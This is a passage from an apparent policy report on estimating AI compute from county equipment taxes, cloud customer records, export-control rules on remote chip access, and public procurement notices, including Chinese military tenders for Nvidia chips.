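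The state refunds anything it collects above $600 million a year, which corresponds to about 55 terawatt-hours. Net revenue would stop rising with electricity use beyond that point, although the companies' filings would still record how much electricity they used. The tax expires in June 2028.

### Loudoun County's tax on computer equipment

Loudoun County is the best place to test whether a local tax can track a stock of computers. Data centers provide almost 40% of its tax revenue, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). By March 1 each year, businesses must declare the equipment they had in the county on January 1 at its original cost, including shipping and installation, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*.

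The county taxes a percentage of that cost, which falls as the equipment ages. The percentages below took effect in 2026 and come from DMA, a property tax consultancy. The tax rate is $4.15 per $100 of assessed value. The example assumes that a company bought 10,000 accelerators in 2025 for $40,000 each, including their servers:

| Tax year | Share of cost taxed | Assessed value | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
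| 2026 | 60% | $240m | $10.0m |
| 2027 | 45% | $180m | $7.5m |
| 2028 | 30% | $120m | $5.0m |
| 2029 | 15% | $60m | $2.5m |
| 2030 | 10% | $40m | $1.7m |
| 2031 onward | 5% | $20m | $0.8m |

By 2029 the assessed value has fallen by three-quarters, but the company still has 10,000 accelerators that run as fast as when they were new. Assessed value mostly reflects what companies bought in the last two or three years, rather than all the hardware they have.

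Loudoun's revenue from the tax has grown quickly. The 2018 figure, from Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend* (2019), is for business computer equipment in general. The figures for 2020 and 2026 come from NetChoice, an industry group that cites county staff, and the 2023 budget figure comes from the broadcaster WUSA9. The last column assumes that today's tax rate applied in every year.

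| Fiscal year | Tax on computer equipment | Implied assessed value |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $195m collected | $4.7bn |
| 2020 | about $330m collected | $8.0bn |
| 2023 | $576m budgeted | $13.9bn |
| 2026 | $1.37bn projected | $33.0bn |

The increase from 2020 to 2026 is about 27% a year, far below the 2.5-fold yearly growth in newly added AI compute worldwide. As in Waugh's import data, the gap exists because much of the equipment isn't for AI and computing power keeps getting cheaper.

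Loudoun County's data center tax forecasts have missed in both directions. In 2018 the county collected 26% more than it had budgeted. Bacon reports in *Loudoun's Golden Goose Lays Fewer Eggs* that during the pandemic the assessed value was $10.1 billion, against a forecast of $11.2 billion. According to Bisnow's *Loudoun County's Data Center Tax Revenue $60M Short Of Projections*, officials said that a chip shortage had delayed new servers, that cloud companies were leaving space empty for later growth, and that operators may have been keeping their machines longer. A shortage would mean fewer computers than expected, while longer use would mean that the same computers were still running at a lower taxable value. Researchers can't tell these two apart from the revenue figure.

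Changes in the tax rules can also look like growth. Before 2026, Loudoun assessed equipment at 50% of its cost in the first year, then 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The new schedule raises the assessed value by about 7% for a company that spent the same amount in each of the last five years, and by about 12% for one whose spending grew by half each year. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a civic group's summary, reports 14% growth in all data center revenue, so the new schedule may explain a good part of the rise in the equipment tax.

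The effect of the rules is even larger in Prince William. Its revenue from data centers' computer equipment grew 24-fold between 2016 and 2025, but the county more than tripled the tax rate over the same period. Dividing each year's revenue by that year's rate shows that the equipment's assessed value grew only about sevenfold.

The companies' tax returns are more useful than the tax revenue figures. Loudoun now requires companies to list their equipment costs by year of purchase for the latest year and the five before it. If the county published the total for each purchase year, analysts could see spending before depreciation and use it to estimate the stock of equipment.

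Prince William County already publishes a single total for the equipment, including furniture and fixtures, that companies there report. The equipment had cost $21.1 billion to buy and had a depreciated value of $5.9 billion. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt, $21.1 billion would buy about 0.8 gigawatts of AI servers if the companies had bought nothing else. That is an upper limit on AI hardware in the county, and probably far above the actual amount.

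Neither county has a separate category for accelerators, so a $400 million order of accelerators currently produces the same tax bill as a $400 million order of web servers. Prince William's report notes that operators replace GPUs sooner than the servers around them and that assessors will have to adapt their methods.

### Missing tenants, shell companies and scattered files

The tax office first has to find out who owns the machines. In a colocation building, each tenant owes tax on its own equipment, and Williams and Rivard report that tenants don't always register or file. Some tenants also sublet part of their space to other companies. Building operators are reluctant to hand over lists of occupants, citing non-disclosure agreements with their customers. Virginia law lets Loudoun County demand the records anyway, and the county has successfully summoned one large operator.

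Reported costs can also be too low. One large operator in Loudoun listed rebates as assets with a negative value, and the state tax commissioner advised in 2022 that rebates meeting certain criteria may reduce the reported cost. Companies that buy accelerators in bulk are likely to get large discounts, so an analyst who divides reported cost by list price would count too few chips.

Ownership records are also hard to follow. Limited liability companies own most Loudoun data centers, and investors often buy the company instead of the land and building, so the name on the deed stays the same. Williams and Rivard explain that the tax office can often identify the new owner only by looking into the new mailing address for the tax bill.

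Developers sometimes ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, usually while negotiating over land, power or tax breaks. These agreements can keep the future user's name out of public files until the project is well advanced. The developer still needs an air permit, so the number of generators may become public before the user's name does. Even without an agreement, officials keep some of their best information private. Fairfax County, for example, collects the amount of leased computer room space and its rent on a property assessment form, the *Data Center Survey*, which it marks confidential.

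Public files are often hard to collect. In California, for example, they are spread among regional air districts, the state energy commission and an environmental review database, according to Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources*. Epoch AI says some sites have no permit documents online.

Rules on publishing permits vary even more from country to country, and few other places have both searchable permits and a yearly tax on servers. Where such records are missing, analysts have to rely more on satellite images, which can also be harder to read. For example, Chinese operators often put a roof over the substation, one of the three features Epoch AI uses to tell an AI data center from a warehouse.

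## Cloud providers' customer records

A county tax file can name the company that owns a server, but owners rent out a large share of AI compute to other companies. A cloud provider has to know who its customers are to bill them, so its files can show that an AI developer in Beijing is renting accelerators in Johor. Customs and power records never contain that information, so ChinaTalk had to model how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad.

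### Identity, usage and training runs

Identity data covers the customer's name, address, payment method and, if the provider checks, its owners. It can show that a Singapore company has a Chinese parent, but not how many accelerators the company rents.

A typical cloud bill lists the type of machine, the region and the hours, from which an analyst can calculate the number of chips. For example, 720,000 H100-hours in a 30-day month equal 1,000 H100s running around the clock. A customer that reserves 1,000 chips for a year pays for them even when they are idle, so its bills show the compute available to it. Measuring how much it used requires the provider's usage logs.

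Some governments have also considered having cloud providers file a report when a customer starts a large training run. Such a report could describe one project in detail. The reports would not cover customers that only run finished models, and a developer that splits its training among several providers might not trigger a report from any of them.

### Why the same chips appear in several files

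Suppose a Malaysian company owns 10,000 H100s. It keeps 2,000 for its own work and rents 8,000 to a cloud company in Singapore. The cloud company uses 5,000 and rents 3,000 to a reseller, which rents them all to an AI developer in Shanghai.

| Company | Chips it owns or rents | Chips in its customer files | Chips it uses itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian owner | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Singapore cloud company | 8,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
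| Reseller | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Shanghai developer | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| **Sum** | | **14,000** | **10,000** |

The customer files add up to 14,000 chips, although only 10,000 exist and the owner rented out only 8,000. An analyst can correct this overcount by subtracting the chips each company rents out from the chips it owns or rents from others. The last column shows the result. This works only if the analyst can see every company in the chain. Without the reseller's file, the 3,000 chips would seem to serve the reseller's country, and China's use would appear to be zero.

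The 2,000 chips that the owner uses itself have no customer, so they don't appear in any customer file. Companies such as Meta and Google use many of their own accelerators this way. Customer records therefore show who rents compute, and even a complete set would not show how much compute a country has.

### The 2024 proposal

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to identify their customers. It would have covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processors, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the rule's main parts.

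Each provider would have had to run a written customer identification program that collected, at a minimum, the customer's name, address, contact details, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. The provider would also have had to identify the account's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. It would have had to verify foreign customers before opening an account and keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

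The proposal would also have required American providers to make sure that each foreign reseller of their services ran its own identification program, and to drop any that refused. If the Malaysian owner in the example had been an American provider, the reseller would have needed a file on the Shanghai developer. But the file would have stayed with the reseller, because Commerce would mainly have received descriptions of the programs, information about customers in general and a yearly certification. The certification would have included the number of customers whose identity the provider had failed to verify.

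Reports on training would have gone directly to the government. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to report any transaction in which a foreign person trained, or could train, a large AI model that might help with malicious cyber activity. The duty would also have applied if an existing customer's plans changed to include such training or make it possible.

Even if every provider had complied, Commerce could not have calculated how much compute foreign customers rent, because the minimum list of customer data included no chip models, quantities or hours. The government could have learned that a company had an account and perhaps that it had trained a large model, but it would have learned nothing about the thousands of accelerators the company might rent to run finished models.

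Nobody has to file anything under the proposal, and it has produced no government dataset. It has also lost part of its legal basis. The training reports were based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The customer identification rules were based on a separate order, which Trump signed in January 2021.

### Why renting a chip has not counted as an export

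For years BIS told companies that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes. If a Chinese company rented an H100 in Thailand, the chip stayed there and the company received the results of its calculations. The rental required no license, so there was no license record of it.

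The view goes back to three BIS advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes. In 2009 BIS concluded that if a customer used rented computers to produce data and sent the data abroad, the customer, not the provider, was the exporter. In 2011 it added that a provider did not need licenses for foreign IT staff who could reach controlled data on its network. In 2014 it found that using software in the cloud without downloading it was not an export of the software. BIS wrote all three opinions before it controlled AI chips, and each addressed a specific set of facts.

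The Remote Access Security Act would change the law behind these opinions. It would let BIS require a license when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from another location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

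The act would give BIS the power to regulate remote access but would not itself restrict any customer. BIS would still have to decide which chips, customers and amounts of compute need a license. Any new data would come from the license applications, which would have to identify the customer and probably the amount of compute.

The House and Senate versions differ in which cloud services they cover. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, objects that the Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service. A company could avoid the rule by training the same model on a managed platform, where the provider also runs much of the software. The House text is broad enough to cover finished software and perhaps access to AI models, in which case the relevant customer records could include people who have never rented a chip.

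The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026, but similar provisions were advancing in other legislation. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December, congressional leaders and the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress still had to pass. The act includes language on remote access backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate's Remote Access Security Act.

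The same package includes the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia has said it will require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors for US government audits. Location data could confirm that a chip is still in Johor, but the government would need the neocloud's customer files to find out who is using it.

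### What the November 2026 rule asks of foreign data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted before Congress did. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H100s. It treats companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. As with chip sales, a customer's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

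The threshold applies to the combined total for all such customers of a data center, and linked data centers that share work count as one. A few racks of newer chips can exceed it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that three racks of Nvidia's GB300, with 72 chips each, come to about 11.7 million TPP, so a fourth would exceed the threshold.

The duty continues after the chips arrive. An operator that begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold needs a license even if it had no part in importing the hardware, and WilmerHale notes that American companies' data centers abroad are not exempt. Access through an intermediary counts too. A license can be necessary even when a customer from a permitted country uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant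 Computing Power* (2026).

An operator therefore has to look past its direct customer, which in the earlier example means finding the Shanghai developer behind the reseller. Its checks must cover direct and indirect ownership, so that a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. The chip exporter must obtain information about these checks and be able to give it to BIS. Companies keep the files, and BIS sees them only if it asks.

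BIS will receive some data routinely:

- License applications from exporters and from data centers that want to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.
- Reports on data centers that serve such customers only with commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos. These need no license.
- Monthly reports on advanced chips sent to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. They list the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the chip model, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review.

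The monthly reports give both the quantity and TPP of chips, so an analyst can convert the shipments into H100-equivalents without assuming anything about price or power. But the reports cover shipments to data centers, so they don't show who rents the chips afterward.

The best test of the rule as a data source will come in February 2027. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, to obtain a license to continue serving them. If most apply, BIS could produce the first official estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Operators that drop these customers or reduce their service to just below the threshold will not file applications.

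BIS also claims that some of these rentals already needed a license. It reads a 2023 rule as covering chips in a data center where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute. If a Chinese company rents 4,000 of the 10,000 H100s at a site, only the new rule applies, but both apply if it rents 6,000. BIS has asked companies that broke the 2023 rule to disclose their violations. National Law Review expects BIS's reading to surprise many companies, since BIS had let them believe that such rentals were legal.

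A large amount of use could go unrecorded under this threshold. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, 3,500 in total, and none of the operators would need a license if they had no other Chinese customers.

It is unclear whether BIS has the legal authority to issue the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to control remote access. If a court agreed that BIS needed that authority, the license requirement could be struck down and the applications would stop. Malaysia is already enforcing the rule and, according to The Rakyat Post, has told data center operators that use chips made with 5-nanometer or more advanced processes to follow it.

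### The case for and against collection

The main argument for collecting customer records is that remote access to chips may be extensive enough to undermine chip export limits. IAPS estimates that such access could raise China's compute by at least 60% in 2026. The estimate comes from an article in The Substrate that put China's rentals at 670,000 H100e. If those rentals add 60%, China has about 1.1 million H100e without them.

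The percentage depends heavily on that base. If China has 2.8 million H100e including rentals, as ChinaTalk estimated, the same 670,000 would add only about 31% to the rest of its compute, so "at least" is too strong. The disagreement is a reason to collect better data, because export policy would look quite different if rentals added 30% to China's compute instead of 60%.

Cost is one objection. Wise (2026) writes that cloud companies have spent nearly twenty years building compliance systems on the understanding that computing power is not an export, and expects the Remote Access Security Act to disrupt those systems. Latham & Watkins suggests that companies consider screening customers' locations and IP addresses and keeping logs of who uses their systems. A small operator with four GB300 racks would need much the same checks as one with four thousand, but has far less revenue to pay for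 them.

Privacy is a stronger objection to the 2024 proposal than to the November rule. The proposal covered ordinary storage and web hosting, so providers would have had to collect payment details and IP addresses from vast numbers of customers who never use an accelerator. A government that wanted to measure AI compute could get most of the relevant data by asking only about accounts that rent more than, say, 500 accelerators, which are a tiny fraction of the total. The companies holding those accounts would still want to keep their computing plans from competitors.

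Customers might also move to providers that don't collect the data. The 2024 proposal applied only to American providers and their resellers, so a customer could have rented the same Nvidia chips from an independent foreign company. The November rule applies to the chips themselves, which makes that harder. A Chinese company can still use Chinese-made accelerators, rent in the United States or spread its work among small providers. If many do, license files will show a fall in Chinese rentals even if Chinese companies use as much compute as before.

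## Public purchases of AI compute

Cloud companies keep their customer records private, but public universities and ministries often have to publish their orders. Tenders and award notices frequently name the chip model, the number of chips and the price, which few other government records do. But most of these documents describe chips that a buyer wants or a supplier has promised, and few show that the chips arrived.

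### From plan to acceptance

A tender is a public invitation to suppliers to bid for a contract. Rules differ between countries, but a large purchase can leave public records at up to six stages:

| Stage | What the buyer may publish | What an analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Purpose, budget, rough timetable | What the buyer hopes to build |
| Tender | Specification, quantity, price ceiling, deadline | Which chips the buyer wants |
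| Award | Winning supplier, price, often model and quantity | Which chips a supplier has promised |
| Contract change | New price, quantity or date | Whether the award still holds |
| Delivery | Usually nothing | That the chips arrived |
| Acceptance | Sometimes a test result or an opening date | That the chips work |

An award is often the last stage that outsiders can see. It identifies the winning bidder but doesn't show that the products were delivered, as The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) points out. How strongly an award suggests delivery depends on local rules. In China, a state buyer has to check that a supplier can fulfill the tender before announcing the winner and signing a contract, according to SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper. Tom's Hardware reports that most Chinese tenders for banned Nvidia chips in one Reuters review made delivery and installation a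 condition of payment, and infers that the sales went through. The condition makes delivery likely but doesn't prove it, because a supplier that never found the chips would not get paid.

Some purchase notices give the chip model and quantity, so an analyst can count the compute without assuming a price or a model. A notice from October 21, 2026 records that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has been on the US Entity List since 2001, bought two Nvidia H200s (2 H100e) for its management school. The university paid Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology 874,700 yuan, or 437,350 yuan (a little over $60,000) per chip, according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

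A server with eight H200s sold on China's unofficial market for more than $900,000 that month, or over $112,000 per chip. If the quantity had been unknown, dividing the university's spending by that price would have given an estimate of one chip instead of the actual two.

The university's cybersecurity school had bought two H200s in September for 796,000 yuan, according to CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs*, so the price per chip rose about 10% in seven weeks. Both notices have since disappeared from the university's website, so anyone building a time series from Chinese notices has to save them as they appear.

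Tenders can also state what the chips are for. In May 2025, a laboratory of China's military, the People's Liberation Army, asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with the help of Chinese language models, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

### Six government programs

Some governments buy their own AI machines, and others pay private companies to run accelerators for researchers and startups. The figures below for Japan and Singapore come from *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The governments or operators announced the rest.

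| Program | Accelerators | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | £225m | Announced November 2023, fully open July 2025 |
| EU and Germany: JUPITER, Jülich | About 24,000 GH200s | €273m contract | Contract signed October 2023, inaugurated September 2025 |
| Japan: ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 H200s | Not stated | Open to users since January 2025 |
| South Korea: 2025 GPU purchase | About 13,000, mostly B200s | 1.46 trillion won | Cloud companies chosen to run them in mid-2025 |
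| India: IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 of several models | 103.7bn rupees for the whole mission | Approved March 2024; chips on offer through private providers in late 2025 |
| Singapore: National Supercomputing Centre | Not stated | S$270m, including training | Funding committed |

The cost column doesn't give a reliable estimate of the number of chips. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per accelerator and JUPITER about €11,400, although both use the same Nvidia product. The Isambard-AI figure covers a whole project, while the JUPITER figure is the price of a supply contract. Assuming $40,000 per accelerator, the middle value in the customs example, would give an estimate of only about 7,200 chips for JUPITER, less than a third of the real number. Singapore's S$270 million can't be converted into a number of chips, because nobody outside the program knows how much of it will go to accelerators.

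Isambard-AI also shows how long it can take to install announced chips. When the British government announced the machine in November 2023, it had already chosen Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build it, so the announced and contracted numbers of chips were the same. The first phase, which began operating in 2024, had 168 chips, or 3% of the total. The full machine opened in July 2025. For much of 2024, a count of installed chips based on the contract would have been more than thirty times too high.

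Other British plans didn't get as far as a contract. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had promised, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, which it revived in June 2025. An analyst adding up announcements would have had to subtract the Edinburgh machine from the total and then add it back, although no chips had been delivered.

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission with a target of at least 10,000 accelerators, and the count later reached 38,000. This increase isn't necessarily growth in India's stock, because private providers own most of these chips and agreed to rent them out at subsidized prices, and some may have been running before the program began. The figure also combines chips of very different speeds.

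These programs are small next to commercial purchases. The British, European and Japanese machines add up to about 36,000 H100e. If all 13,000 South Korean chips were B200s, they would add about 30,000, and if every Indian chip were equivalent to an H100, India would add 38,000. The total would be about 104,000 H100e, less than 4% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute.

### Nvidia chips in Chinese tenders

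Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so state buyers there can name them openly. The earliest evidence was of small purchases. *China’s military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban*, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times in January 2024, describes more than 100 tenders in which state bodies bought A100s. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought six to train a model, and Tsinghua University bought two H100s.

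Reuters followed up in April 2024 with a report on purchases made between November 20, 2023 and February 28, 2024, just after the US widened its ban. It looked only at tenders whose winners were public and found ten buyers and eleven little-known sellers, according to The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*. It could not determine whether the sellers had used stock from before the ban. This is a general weakness of award notices as evidence of smuggling, because they show when a chip was sold inside China but not when it arrived. A chip that entered legally in 2023 could appear in a tender years later. This matters less for counting the chips in China, since the chip is in the country either way.

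**Military procurement records, 2019–2025.** The most detailed study comes from the corporate data firm WireScreen, which reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. More than 540 of them, about one in seven, name a specific accelerator. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives counts for four Nvidia models:

| Model | Records | US export status |
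|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Banned for China since 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Legal for about a year, until October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Banned for China since 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | Legal until October 2023 |

These are counts of documents, so a record for one A100 counts the same as a record for a hundred. They can show that interest in a model continued after a ban, which is WireScreen's main point, but not how many chips the military has.

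It is also uncertain how many of the records led to a purchase. The title of WireScreen's study uses "acquiring", while The Wire China, reporting on it, writes that military units "sought out" specific models 540 times. "Sought out" is safer because WireScreen found failed tenders and supplier shortages. If a unit wants 16 H100s and finds a supplier only on its third tender, its tenders total 48 chips but it has bought 16. Export controls make failed tenders more common, so tighter controls could increase the number of requests while reducing the number of chips that arrive.

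The largest contract in the study is similarly ambiguous. The National University of Defense Technology awarded the distributor Digital China 395.99 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 servers. The cluster would have 3,792 accelerators if each server had eight, but the average price is about $116,000 per server, and a server with eight H200s cost around $300,000 in late 2025. Many of the servers may therefore have fewer accelerators, older ones or none.

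Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, WireScreen's summary of its full report, explains that buyers often disguised American accelerators in procurement records by listing them inside "domestic" Chinese servers. For example, a buyer might order a machine with Nvidia chips from Sugon or Inspur, two Chinese server makers. Anyone classifying the purchase by server brand would then count it as Chinese hardware.

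Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) draw narrower conclusions from a larger collection of military documents. Their *China's Military AI Wish List* examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most were for projects with small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. The researchers state that the requests don't show whether any proposal led to a working system. McFaul and Bresnick have since found hundreds of requests for American AI hardware, but they say they can't assess the scale on which the PLA uses it.

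**Investment approvals in western China, 2025.** Bloomberg's study used a different kind of record, the approvals that companies need from local officials to build data centers in China. It counted 115,000 H100s and H200s across 39 planned data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, according to The Decoder, and local officials had approved projects there in late 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 80,500 of the chips, or 70%, were meant for one site. If that site were never finished, the total would fall to about 34,500.

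The documents did not explain how the developers would get the chips. Bloomberg found a data center under construction in Yiwu County, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. The construction is good evidence that the developers were serious, but the building could hold Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. Developers also have a reason to list the best hardware in their applications, because an ambitious project may attract land, power and subsidies.

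Some plans also list a future user. The energy company Nyocor planned to install 250 H100 servers, with about 2,000 chips, and lease them to Infinigence AI, a company that sells computing power. A cloud provider's customer records would include this relationship only after the servers were running.

Analysts can test a plan by checking whether its numbers are consistent. A June 2025 tender by Urumqi Jiangsuan described a hub of 20,000 petaflops with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 gaming cards and 4,500 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to NDTV's *Explained* (2025), a Reuters story. At their 16-bit rating of 989 trillion operations per second, the H200s would provide about 7,900 petaflops, which is consistent with the total. But if each Huawei server had eight chips at roughly 775 trillion operations per second each, those servers alone would provide about 27,900 petaflops, more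 than the hub's stated total. The servers must have fewer chips than that, or the planners used another number format.

Smaller tenders are often more believable because they give a delivery date and a manageable quantity. In July 2025, a company owned by the government of Binhai county in Jiangsu sought 48 servers with 384 H200s, to be delivered by the end of the year. Even so, Reuters, which reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers, said only that institutions had "bought or sought to acquire" the chips. The papers can confirm possession, which a tender alone cannot do. For example, researchers from Shanghai and Guangzhou reported training a model on four H200s.

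None of these studies can produce a national total. C4ADS found purchases of 56 chips, while the plans Bloomberg reviewed included about 2,000 times as many. The true number in state projects could be almost anywhere in between.

### Counting "sovereign" compute

Many governments pay for domestic data centers because they don't want to depend on foreign ones. Whether such a data center counts as the country's own compute depends on the analyst's criterion: where the building is, who paid for it, who operates it or who designed the chips.

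*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. The researchers used an AI search tool to look for projects in each of 193 countries, checked the sources by hand and recorded who operated each project. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. The projects represent $360 billion of existing and planned investment. The researchers used investment as a proxy for computing capacity because most projects did not publish their number of GPUs.

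| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Company from another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Chinese companies that operate data centers in China are counted in the Chinese row, not the host-country row. US companies operate a small share of the projects but nearly half by value. The operator's nationality matters legally because a government can often make demands of its own companies even when their equipment is abroad. An American company that runs a data center in Europe may have to comply with demands from both the US and the local government.

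The US share of investment could be anywhere from 48%, if US companies run none of the projects without a known operator, to 84%, if they run all of them. Among projects with a known operator, US companies have about 75% of the value.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

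0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The US government might have some legal claim over 76% of global capacity. The researchers present this as a rough initial estimate and warn that it may be too high because Chinese projects are hard to find. The calculation also combines Synergy's figure, which covers only existing capacity, with the 48%, which includes planned projects. About 12% of the 775 projects had reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks, and in Malaysia the share was 30%.

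A legal claim is also weaker than control, because the host government can object, the company can go to court, and cutting off a customer abroad may require negotiation. The figures are more useful as a reason for caution when adding up national programs. If a government announces $1 billion for "sovereign" compute and an American cloud company runs the chips, one analyst may count them as the host's and another as American.

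The dependence extends to chip design, since every AI project in the collection with public information on its GPUs used American designs. If sovereignty depends on who designed the chips, almost none of the compute is sovereign, not even Isambard-AI, JUPITER and ABCI 3.0, which public institutions run themselves.

### Cloud budgets, secret contracts and private projects

Public bodies increasingly rent compute, and rental contracts may state an amount of money or time instead of a number of chips. The Pentagon's main cloud agreement, signed in 2022 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, allows up to $9 billion of spending on all kinds of cloud services, so readers can infer almost nothing about accelerators from that ceiling.

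A narrower contract permits at least a rough calculation. WireScreen found that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded the computing company Paratera an agreement worth 20 million yuan for GPU time. The hourly prices here are illustrative:

20 million yuan ÷ 10 yuan per GPU-hour = 2 million GPU-hours

2 million ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 228 GPUs running for a year

The estimate doubles to about 457 GPUs at 5 yuan an hour, and falls by two-thirds if the agreement lasts three years. It could also be zero, if the buyer never uses the agreement. These GPUs count toward the military's compute use, but China's total stock already includes them.

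Some requests state compute in units that can't be converted to a number of GPUs. In July 2024, a PLA unit asked for 10 million "core hours" and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Core hours normally measure time on ordinary processors, not GPUs.

Other purchases are missing from public records because they are secret, probably including some of the largest military ones. Probasco and colleagues had access only to unclassified requests. In the Chinese records that The Wire China examined, officials had concealed the names of some buyers, which generally indicates a sensitive state body. Records without a buyer's name still help in estimating a national total, because the chips are in China whoever bought them, but they can't be matched with a site or a later delivery.

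Public records show even less about the chips that private companies buy with state subsidies. Japan's economy ministry said in April 2024 that it would give five companies up to 72.5 billion yen for AI computing facilities. The companies choose and buy their own chips, so the public record is a subsidy decision rather than a tender that lists the chip model and quantity. The subsidy also covers only part of the cost. If it pays half, the projects cost up to 145 billion yen, and an analyst who took the ministry's figure as the whole budget would miss half of the spending.

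## Laws that limit the reuse of these records

Anyone may copy a published tender, but the law restricts what officials can do with most other records on AI compute. The rules depend on whether an official wants to share a record with another agency, use it for a new purpose, publish it or send it abroad. For example, BIS can give a license application to federal prosecutors but not to a newspaper, while EIA can't give either of them a data center's answers to a confidential survey.

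### Handing a record to another agency

Section 4820 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, sets the confidentiality rules for export licenses. The rules cover applications, licenses, BIS's decisions, the reports companies must file and evidence from investigations. An agency that holds information relevant to enforcing export controls must share it with the other agencies that enforce them, as long as this doesn't expose intelligence or law enforcement sources. Agencies without an enforcement role can receive license information case by case.

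The EIA has no such role, but it would have a good reason to ask for H200 applications, because the US shipment totals in them could help it estimate how much of the country's data center load comes from AI.

Agencies have long been able to share records with each other that they must keep secret from the public. The Justice Department concluded in *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981) that Commerce could routinely give license data to police and intelligence agencies. It relied on the Paperwork Reduction Act, which lets agencies share the answers they collect on federal forms unless another law forbids it. The export law of the time did not forbid it, because it barred disclosure only to the public. The 2018 export law has similar wording, so the reasoning probably still holds. Staff at the agency that receives the data are subject to the same secrecy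 rules and penalties as staff at the agency that collected it.

The Paperwork Reduction Act covers answers to identical questions that an agency puts to ten or more people or companies. A license form meets that definition, but a letter from BIS to a single chipmaker does not. The Justice Department found the letter a harder case, partly because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information without legal authority. Its solution was for the commerce secretary to decide that sharing a whole class of information served the national interest.

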